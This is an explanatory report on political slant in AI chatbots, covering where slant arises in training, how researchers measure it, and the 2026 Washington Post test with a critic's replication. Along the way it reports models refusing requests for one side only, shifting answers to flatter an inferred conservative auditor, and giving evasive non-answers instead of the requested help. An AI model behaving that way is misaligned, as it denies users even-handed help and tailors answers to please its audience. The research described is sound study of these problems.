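# Political slant in AI models, and whether one model's slant is evidence about others

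## What political slant in a language model is, and where it can come from

A language model is a computer system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build on their language models. Researchers have found that many of the answers chatbots give to political questions favour one side. Political slant is a consistent tendency to favour one side in this way. A single lopsided answer does not amount to slant, because the same model can answer the same question differently an hour later.

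In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) described a Washington Post test of the models behind several chatbots. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Google's model presented both sides more than 90 percent of the time, while the model of the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's. These results count against both conclusions people tend to draw from a figure like OpenAI's, that AI leans left or that OpenAI has a problem its competitors do not. How far a finding about one model applies to others depends on what produced the slant, which can have several sources.

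### How a chatbot is made

Developers begin with pretraining, the largest training stage. They gather a huge collection of documents, much of it from the web, and train the model to predict each next piece of text from what precedes it. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Pretraining can introduce slant unintentionally, because the web does not contain equal amounts of every opinion. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the training data of open-source models and found that every dataset skewed left. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances of the models, and in most cases the correlation already held for the base model. This does not prove that the texts caused the stances, but later training cannot explain a base model's stances, because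 it has not happened yet. Developers can also introduce slant deliberately during pretraining by choosing which documents to include.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. The people who write the examples pass on their own habits, such as which topics they add caveats to. A developer who wants a conservative or a socialist chatbot can choose examples accordingly. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but differ in their later training, and found that they had markedly different preferences among sources of information.

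In preference training, people or another model compare or score the model's answers, and the training rewards the answers that rate better. Raters who find one side's arguments more reasonable will push the model toward that side, even if nobody asked them to. Companies also use these rewards deliberately to influence a model's slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training, including answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal.

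Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested how much these later stages matter. They described disputes between two countries to seven base models from laboratories in the United States, France and China, and to the finished chat version of each. In one dispute, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Six of the seven base models were near neutral. After the later training, six of the seven families had moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, moved the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

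That result is uncertain because Qwen was the only model to end up clearly on China's side, and a six-to-one split among seven families could be chance. Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model might have a lean that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Still, the Qwen contrast is hard to explain by pretraining alone. This need not contradict what Ceron and colleagues found, because the two studies concern different disputes. A model could well take its line on domestic policy from web text and its line on China from later training.

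After training, the company writes a system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. This is the easiest stage to change because it needs no retraining. Anthropic asks for balance in its system prompt and reports that the wording can make a substantial difference but does not always work. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the left-leaning slant that Americans perceived. A system prompt can presumably also cause slant by accident, for example by asking for answers so short that they leave little room for a second side.

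Many chatbots also search the web while answering, which adds a source of slant outside the model. The search system determines which pages come back, and the model selects which of them to use and which facts to take from each. Khan and colleagues showed twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names attached, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and telling them to ignore the source made little difference. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that OpenAI's models with search tended to cite sources rated both highly credible and left-leaning. If the ratings are right, a developer who asks only for reliable sources may also get a political lean.

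A model's answer can be slanted even when the pages it draws on are balanced. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article on the same event, for 1,907 questions. The answers carried over slanted facts from some of the articles more than from others. Newer and larger models did no better, and the side the answers favored most changed from one generation of models to the next. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted, so the exact amounts are uncertain. Developers can also easily create slant on purpose by controlling what a model searches. For the experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built a slanted chatbot by restricting its searches to left-leaning or right-leaning news sites and adding a matching system prompt.

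### The forms slant takes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their state should limit how much landlords can raise the rent each year. The chatbot can take a side by answering yes. Or it can give no verdict but present only the arguments for a limit, saying that it keeps families in their homes and lets tenants plan ahead.

Slant in framing is harder to detect. "A cap may discourage building, although it protects tenants" and "a cap protects tenants, although it may discourage building" make the same two claims, but most readers will get different impressions from them. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) count this kind of framing as covert bias, along with adding caveats to only one side and demanding stricter proof from one side.

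A chatbot can slant an answer by omission, laying out both sides' arguments but leaving out a relevant fact. It might not mention that most economists expect a rent cap to reduce the supply of apartments, or that most voters want one. Lai and colleagues point out that an account can be skewed in this way even when every sentence in it is true.

The last form of slant is refusal. A chatbot that helped a landlords' association draft a letter against the rent cap, but declined to help a tenants' union draft one in favour, would favour the landlords without stating any view on rent. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for separate critiques of Christianity and Islam. It wrote a long list of harms for Christianity, but declined to attack Islam in general and offered narrower criticism of particular laws, movements and interpretations.

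A reader can spot a verdict in a single answer, but detecting one-sided refusal, and often framing, requires comparing answers to matched requests. This is one reason two competent tests of the same model can disagree. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) adds two more forms, dismissing the user's political view and amplifying it. It excludes web search on the ground that separate systems handle it, so its results do not cover answers that draw on live pages. Researchers who study newspapers have the same difficulty with definitions. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) uses separate definitions of political bias, including loaded evaluation, selective choice of issues and interpretive framing, and an article could easily count as biased under one but not another.

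### Why there is no agreed zero point

Calling an answer slanted requires some idea of what an unslanted answer would be. There are at least four possible standards, and they lead to different answers on rent caps.

One could take the public's view. In a survey by the property company Redfin, *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps*, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted limits on rent increases. Support is lower for a concrete proposal, but still a majority. GBH (2026), a Boston broadcaster, reported a poll in which 56 percent of Massachusetts residents backed a 5 percent cap and 26 percent opposed it.

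The midpoint between the parties is another candidate, but it depends on whose views are counted. Voters of both parties favour rent caps. Democratic politicians disagree about them. The Biden administration proposed a 5 percent cap for large landlords, while Maura Healey, the governor of Massachusetts, opposes the one in her state.

Experts give a third answer. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls a panel of leading economists. In its *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, 2 percent of the panel, weighted by confidence, agreed that the Biden cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off over ten years, and 74 percent disagreed. Seventy-two percent expected the cap to substantially reduce the number of apartments for rent.

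Finally, one can require only that the chatbot treat both sides alike, regardless of where opinion lies. Anthropic uses roughly this standard, aiming for equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing views.

Suppose a chatbot is asked about a rent cap and answers, "A cap would help current tenants, but most economists expect it to shrink the supply of rental housing and to do little for middle-income households." This is a fair summary by the standard of expert consensus, but it leans away from public opinion, since about four in five Americans want a cap. It also fails the test of equal treatment, because it cites economists against the cap and gives the case for it only half a sentence. Giving each side three sentences would satisfy equal treatment, but an economist could reasonably complain that the answer presents a lopsided professional debate as an even one.

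Experts can settle only part of the question. In the Clark Center's *Housing in New York*, 32 of the 41 economists who answered disagreed that a four-year rent freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing. Several added that existing tenants would gain. Weighing those tenants' security against the interests of people still looking for an apartment is a matter of values, so a voter can accept everything the economists expect and still want the freeze.

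The choice of standard also changes results with real data. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, asked ChatGPT neutral questions before the 2024 European Parliament election and counted which parties and politicians it mentioned. The radical right came up more often than its polling or past results would justify, but not more often than its share of media coverage would. The count did not separate friendly mentions from hostile ones, which may help explain why it points the opposite way from studies that ask models for opinions and find a lean to the left.

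### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no standard could deliver complete neutrality. They reason that a moderate position is still a position, that saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that neutrality itself rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that some political views reject. They also argue that no one could verify neutrality, since the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. On the technical side, they add that people with views of their own write the training data and rate the answers. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, compares AI models to flat maps of the globe, all of which distort something. The Mercator map, for example, shows Greenland as about the same size as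 Africa, which is actually 14 times larger.

Some answers can still be more slanted than others, just as some maps are much worse than others for a given purpose, and a mapmaker can say which property a map preserves. Fisher and colleagues similarly borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They think it is worth approximating because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds on questions where reasonable people differ. Each of their eight techniques has a drawback. Refusing to discuss rent caps, for example, is safe but doesn't help the user. Presenting every reasonable view is fair, but it makes answers long, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Another technique doesn't require any model to be neutral and instead lets users compare many models with different leanings, which works only if the models don't all lean the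 same way.

### Three inferences from one model to another

When a test shows that one model has a political slant, a reader might conclude that another model has the same slant, that the same process shaped both models, or that someone could tune the other model to have that slant. People often treat these conclusions as one, but each needs different evidence.

The conclusion about direction has some support on American issues. Polarization Research Lab had 10,007 Americans judge answers from 24 models, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. Guessing the direction of one of these models from another would therefore usually have been right. Such guesses are much less reliable between models from different countries, because in Bladon and Bent's experiment the Western models moved against China and most of the Chinese models moved towards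 it.

In that experiment, later training shifted all seven families, but in different directions, so a similar training process does not imply a similar slant. Two models can also lean the same way for unrelated reasons, one because of web text and the other because of its raters. Knowing which ingredients the models share helps in judging whether one model's slant is evidence about the other's. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. The study looked at cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, so it is at best suggestive about politics.

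Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on roughly 500 prompts for each of two goals, and its score for even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent. Their method places each answer on a scale from left to right and gives the highest reward to the middle. A developer who moved the highest reward to one end would presumably get a partisan model with about the same effort. This makes it likely that others could tune similar models in either direction, but it is not evidence that any particular company has done so.

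## How political slant is measured

Researchers measure political slant in five main ways. They give models political questionnaires, compare the models' answers with opinion polls, look for a stance in longer answers, ask them to do the same task for opposing sides, or have members of the public rate what the models write. These methods measure different behaviour, and the same model can look far left by one method and almost perfectly even-handed by another.

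### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, which has been online since 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each, with no neutral option. The website converts the choices into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian). To test a model, researchers send it each proposition with the four options and enter its choices on the website.

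In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 26 models, ten times each. Twenty-five landed in the economically left, socially libertarian quarter of the chart. Their economic scores ranged widely, from −0.4 for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to −6.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and analysing the scores. Only 18 of the propositions affect the economic score, while another 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. The formula can produce misleading results for models that ignore the propositions. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on economics and about +4.4 on social questions, which looks distinctly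 authoritarian. A model that picks at random lands, on average, in the exact centre and looks moderate.

The smallest of the eight models in the study, a version of Google's Gemma 3, scored near the centre, but its individual answers pointed left about as often as right, as random answers would. In the largest version of Gemma 3, 71 percent of the economic answers pointed left. Before concluding that a small model is more neutral than a large one, readers should therefore check whether the small model was responding to the questions at all.

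The names of the scales can also mislead. Sakhawat and colleagues compared the models' results with those from a second questionnaire, which scores attitudes to authority separately from cultural progressivism. The Political Compass social score correlated strongly with progressivism (0.72) but hardly at all with the authority measure (0.03). A model described as "libertarian" on the basis of this test is therefore probably culturally progressive.

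A more basic objection is that models often don't give a valid answer unless the prompt makes them choose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the propositions and the four options without requiring a choice. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant one gave valid answers for 76 percent of the propositions. In 63 percent of a sample of invalid answers, the model set out arguments for both sides. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had used prompts meant to make models choose. A score obtained this way describes how a model answers when pressed to choose, which many users will never see.

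Voting-advice questionnaires have the same problem, but their results are easier to interpret. Voters in several European countries fill them in before an election to see which parties they agree with, so a model that takes one gets a percentage of agreement with each party. The questionnaires are short, however, and experts choose the statements. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), rewording one question about Swiss politics changed a model's answer from no to yes.

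In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions instead of using a short questionnaire. The models voted for or against 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, and the researchers compared these votes with those of the parties. They removed the motions' preambles, which often contain persuasive language. They used every motion from a given period, so nobody could influence the result by picking the topics.

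The models generally came out on the centre-left, but the Dutch results were more mixed. The models were close to the centre-left parties on economics but nearer to the Christian Democrats than to the greens on cultural questions. Most of the models were small or old, so current chatbots may differ. The method is also imperfect because parties sometimes vote tactically, and a model that tends to answer "for" will seem close to whichever parties support the most motions.

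### Comparison with survey respondents

Researchers can also ask a model questions from public opinion polls and measure whose answers its own resemble. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) did this with six models and 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. All six leaned left, although telling them that a conservative Republican was asking changed their answers a great deal.

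A common measure of resemblance is the normalized Wasserstein distance. Suppose that a poll asks about stricter gun laws and offers four answers, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". Researchers ask the model many times, or read off the probability it assigns to each answer. In this invented example, the model's shares are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Democrats' shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and Republicans' are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The next step is to add the shares up from left to right:

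| | Strongly favour | Favour or stronger | Oppose or anything before it | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Democrats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between two rows, divided by the number of options minus one:

distance = (sum of absolute gaps between cumulative shares) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options.

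The gaps between the model and Democrats are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.4. Dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.13. The gaps between the model and Republicans are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1.6 and give a distance of 0.53. A distance of 0 means identical answers, and 1 means the two sides' answers are all at opposite ends of the scale. Using cumulative shares makes the order of the options count, so moving someone from "strongly favour" to "favour" adds a third as much distance as moving them to "strongly oppose".

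This measure's main flaw is that it mixes what a model answers with how much its answers vary. A model that guesses at random gives each option a share of 0.25. Its distance is 0.23 from Democrats and 0.17 from Republicans, so it counts as closer to Republicans even though it has no view on guns. A model that always answers "strongly favour" gives the most common Democratic answer every time, but is still 0.27 away from Democrats because Democrats disagree with one another. Researchers can catch both cases by looking at each option's share of the answers as well as the distance.

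### Stance and emphasis in longer answers

People rarely give chatbots multiple-choice questions about politics, so many researchers ask ordinary questions, let the model answer in its own words and then classify the answer. They usually use a judge model for this, a language model that scores other models' answers.

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir and the war in Ukraine. They posed each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. They then tried to shift that stance by supplying a counterargument, supplying arguments for both sides, reversing the question or translating it. Reversing the question is a useful check because some models tend to say yes. If a model agrees both that Russia was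 justified in attacking Ukraine and that it was unjustified, its answers reflect that tendency rather than a stance on the war.

The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the question was in. Some questions asked which of two named countries was justified, which makes a balanced answer less likely. A label such as "pro-Greece" also doesn't show whether the answer strongly endorsed Greece or was careful and leaned only slightly towards it.

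Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured which arguments models emphasize. They asked eight models 28 neutral questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater had listed arguments on both sides of each topic. A judge model marked whether each answer asserted an argument, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. The researchers also counted the words given to each argument and checked which arguments remained when they cut the length limit to as little as 50 words.

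All eight models leaned socially libertarian and economically left, whether the researchers looked at which arguments appeared, which survived shortening or how much space they got. Critics object that questionnaires force models to pick a side, but these models leaned the same way when nobody forced them to. The economic finding rests on only nine topics, though. The method also assumes that the listed arguments deserve equal attention, so a model that sensibly leaves out a weak argument from one side's list will look slanted.

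Other researchers test models on writing tasks. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such test, IssueBench, which uses realistic requests for writing help. The test showed persistent slants that varied by issue, and a single left-right score would hide that variation.

### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test checks whether a model helps both sides of a political issue equally well. A researcher might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a rent cap and then, in a separate conversation, for one against it. If the first essay is three detailed paragraphs and the second is a few bullet points, the model fails the test.

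Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The table shows the results next to the Political Compass economic scores that Sakhawat and colleagues reported for four of the same models.

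| Model | Even-handedness, paired prompts | Economic score, Political Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | −6.5 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | not tested |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | −5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | −4.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest left of all 26 models on the questionnaire and the most even-handed in the paired prompts. These results are compatible, because a model may choose "agree" when it has to answer whether the rich should pay more tax and still write equally good essays for both sides. But a questionnaire score is evidently weak evidence of how a model will handle a request for help, and vice versa.

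Anthropic separately scored how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers and Llama 4 in 31 percent. Llama 4 refused most often, in 9 percent of cases, while Grok 4 almost never refused.

The comparison between companies is rough because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which asks for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Differences of one or two points are too small to mean much. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent, so this test can no longer show much difference between Anthropic's models.

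As with the economists and the rent cap, equal treatment can make a lopsided debate look even, so a model may lose points for honestly writing a stronger case for the better-supported side. Anthropic also concentrated on American politics and counted every topic equally. It scored a single answer to a short prompt, so it would miss slant that builds up over a long conversation.

OpenAI used a related approach in October 2025, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from an angry liberal wording to an angry conservative one. The immigration versions, for example, include a question about the border's role in security and humanitarian concerns and a claim that the country "is being invaded". A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one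 side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, more on angry conservative ones, and the most on angry liberal ones. The scores measure how much bias an answer contains, but not whether it leans left or right.

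OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is of little use for judging how ChatGPT answers political questions, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, for example, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing their own products, and each decided what counts as bias, wrote the questions and used one of its own models as the main judge. OpenAI tested only its own models, against sample answers based on its own rules for how models should behave. Anthropic included competitors' models, two of which scored slightly higher than Claude, and released its prompts and judging instructions so that others can repeat the test. That makes its results easier to trust, although Anthropic still chose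 even-handedness as the standard and trains its models for it.

### Ratings by users

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth measured slant by asking the public to judge it. Their study used 10,007 American raters and found a Democratic lean in nearly all of 24 models. Polarization Research Lab reports that the raters compared answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations in all. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer.

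Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. The average answers from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In one answer that raters saw as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

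This method has an advantage over the others because Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant, despite having good reason to disagree. It also avoids asking a model to judge another model. But raters can mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. Hall acknowledges that what users find neutral may be inaccurate, and that some accurate statements will never seem neutral. A company that trained its models only to please such raters might teach them to be vague about settled facts. According to Harrison, surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat regularly.

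### Judge models and their errors

Judge models made the larger tests affordable, so their mistakes affect many of the published figures. They seem to do well on narrow questions. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had two people check 200 items for each of the judge's three tasks. The judge agreed with each person slightly more than the two people agreed with each other on whether an answer contained a given argument. Alali and colleagues had people check 60 labels and found 58 correct, though a sample of 60 can't rule out a true error rate of one in ten. Their main judge and the second model they used to check it were both among the nine models being tested.

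Broader questions, such as whether two essays are equally good, are harder to judge. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness for 92 percent of the pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people. That may well be true, but the two models could also agree because they miss the same things.

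Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Llama 4 would therefore probably have scored higher than 66 percent with GPT-5 as the judge. Claude's standard seems closer to what a user would want, but the size of the gap between Llama 4 and the other models depends partly on that standard.

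A judge might also have its own political slant. Sakhawat and colleagues had 26 models place 1,063 news articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points further left than media-monitoring organizations did, and they were much better at recognizing far-left articles than far-right ones. The organizations had rated whole news outlets, so some of the disagreement may come from articles that were unusual for their outlet. Still, a judge with this tendency would overstate how far left an answer is. The average shift ranged from almost nothing for GPT-4o to one point for a small Microsoft model, so the choice of judge can matter a lot.

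### The dispute over wording and format

Researchers disagree about whether a slant score reflects the model or only the wording of the question. Röttger and colleagues argued for the second view using the Political Compass test. They tried ten wordings that differed only in the opening of the prompt, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". Mistral 7B scored −3.6 on economics when asked for its "perspective" and −6.0 when asked how it "perceived" the propositions. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on economics and from −1.9 to −4.4 on social questions, and it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions across the ten wordings. A model's most extreme results were farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the same test.

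Debevc and colleagues tested each of their eight models in 300 configurations that combined 14 languages with different instructions, answer labels and option orders. Changing the language often shifted the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Letting a model write out an answer before choosing an option appeared to shift them by up to two points, although few of those comparisons kept everything else the same. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues also found that wording affects the scores, while technical settings such as the amount of randomness in the answers hardly do.

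Sakhawat and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave seven newer models three questionnaires, using ten openings from Röttger's study. Differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variance in scores, and differences in wording accounted for less than 2 percent.

Both findings can be right, because the share of variance attributed to the model depends on how much the models differ. Suppose two models average −1 and −5 on economics, and wording moves each of them half a point up or down. The variance between the models is 4 and the variance from wording is 0.25, so the model accounts for 94 percent of the total. If the models instead average −2.75 and −3.25, and wording moves them just as much, the model's share drops to 20 percent. Röttger and colleagues asked how far a single model can move, while Sakhawat and colleagues asked whether those movements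 are large compared with the differences between models.

The experiments also differed in what they varied. Sakhawat and colleagues changed one sentence in an otherwise fixed English template that allowed only an answer code. They did not test the languages and formats that moved scores in the larger experiment. Their figure for wording also covers only shifts shared by all seven models. If a phrase pushes one model left and another right, the effect is counted in the unexplained remainder, which was between 1.5 and 8 percent. Even if all of that came from wording, the differences between the models would still be much larger. Newer models may also be steadier than GPT-3.5.

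A ranking of models on one fixed test is fairly trustworthy, and so is the general direction of a model's slant. Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 stayed in the same quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Exact scores are much less trustworthy. Comparing scores from different studies to conclude that one model is more slanted than another is risky, because the difference could easily come from the prompts.

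When prompts vary enough, they can affect measured slant more than the choice of model does. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write passages for, against and neutral on 14 topics in 16 languages. They then located each neutral passage between the model's own arguments for and against. Language explained about five times as much of the variation in that neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways across languages and topics, and the average pattern of ten models predicted that of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61. The passages for and against were uneven in 14.5 percent of pairs, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change. On those topics, the imbalance ran in the same direction in every model.

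## The Washington Post's 2026 test, and how changing the prompt changed the result

The 80 percent figure for OpenAI's model comes from a Washington Post test that went viral in June 2026. One critic has since repeated it with fewer instructions. Other researchers have told models who was asking, or collected answers from people's own ChatGPT accounts. The results differ so much that the 80 percent figure means little without the prompt that produced it.

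### What the Post did

Schaul took the questions from the user-rating study by Westwood, Hall and Grimmer, who had written them to resemble things people might ask a chatbot. The 30 questions covered subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy, single-payer health care and Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending.

The Post sent the questions to six models through an API, the interface that software developers use, rather than through the chatbot apps. In a system prompt, it told each model to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and not in the first person. It also told them not to mention details of the prompt or give "the essay" a title. The original study had used the same instructions with a longer word limit.

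A reporter read the answers, picked out phrases that supported a left-leaning or right-leaning position, and recorded whether each answer included one side or both. The Post also asked every question five times and used a small OpenAI model to classify the repeated answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases, and the shares of one-sided and two-sided answers stayed about the same. Chance variation therefore can't explain much of the result. But every repeat used the same prompt, so this check didn't test the effect of changing it.

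Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full shares, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model versions.

| Model | Left-leaning arguments only | Right-leaning arguments only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
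| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceX) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya's place in the middle of the table is surprising, because Gab is a right-wing social media site that advertises the model's "conservative principles".

Each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by a single question in the first column. But Claude never gave only right-leaning arguments, while Grok did so a third of the time. Grok argued only one side in 73 percent of its answers, compared with 7 percent for Gemini. Mediaite calls these two by far the most balanced models, which is true if balance is measured by subtracting the second column from the first, giving 7 points for both. But someone who asks Grok one question will probably get only one side of the argument, and Grok's balance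 across topics won't help them.

Gemini's score also depends on what counts as balance. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, which was that conquest could strengthen the economy. Under the Post's method, this counts as a two-sided answer, but many readers would think a model that only said no had answered better.

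Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the Post, said after publication that it couldn't replicate the findings and that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products and that Claude usually has more room for context. SpaceX, DeepSeek and Gab didn't respond.

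### The same questions with fewer instructions

One critic of the Post's article tested Anthropic's objection on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The critic first used the Post's prompt and got results similar to the Post's. This makes OpenAI's statement puzzling, unless the company tested something else, such as ChatGPT itself. The critic then removed the word limit, and after that the rest of the system prompt.

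The last step was to drop questions built around a fringe position. A question stayed in only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Most Republicans don't want to conquer foreign territory, ban labour unions or live under an authoritarian government, so a model that rejects those ideas isn't taking the Democrats' side.

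| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's prompt | similar | 38% |
| Word limit removed | 62% | 16.7% |
| Whole system prompt removed | 34% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

In the final condition, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers, almost the reverse of the Post's result, and Claude did so in all of its answers.

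The first two changes altered what the models wrote, while the last only altered which answers counted. Judging by the percentages, the last change seems to have removed 11 of the 30 questions, which GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to about two-thirds of the time. The critic had a good reason for leaving them out, but a stricter or looser threshold than 30 percent would have changed the final figure. The word limit might also have appeared to have a larger or smaller effect if the critic had dropped the fringe questions first.

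Lack of space can't fully explain the effect of the word limit, because Gemini included both sides within 30 words in 93 percent of its answers. The limit seems to force a model to leave something out, and GPT-5.5 usually left out the conservative argument. That is informative about GPT-5.5 and matters to anyone who asks for a short answer, but it doesn't measure what the model writes when it has space.

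For GPT-5.5, the other instructions mattered more than the word limit, even though none of them mentions politics. When the critic tested each instruction separately, the one about the title had a surprisingly large effect. The word "essay" may explain this, since essays usually argue for something. Versions of the instruction without that word appeared to support this explanation, but the differences were within the margin of error.

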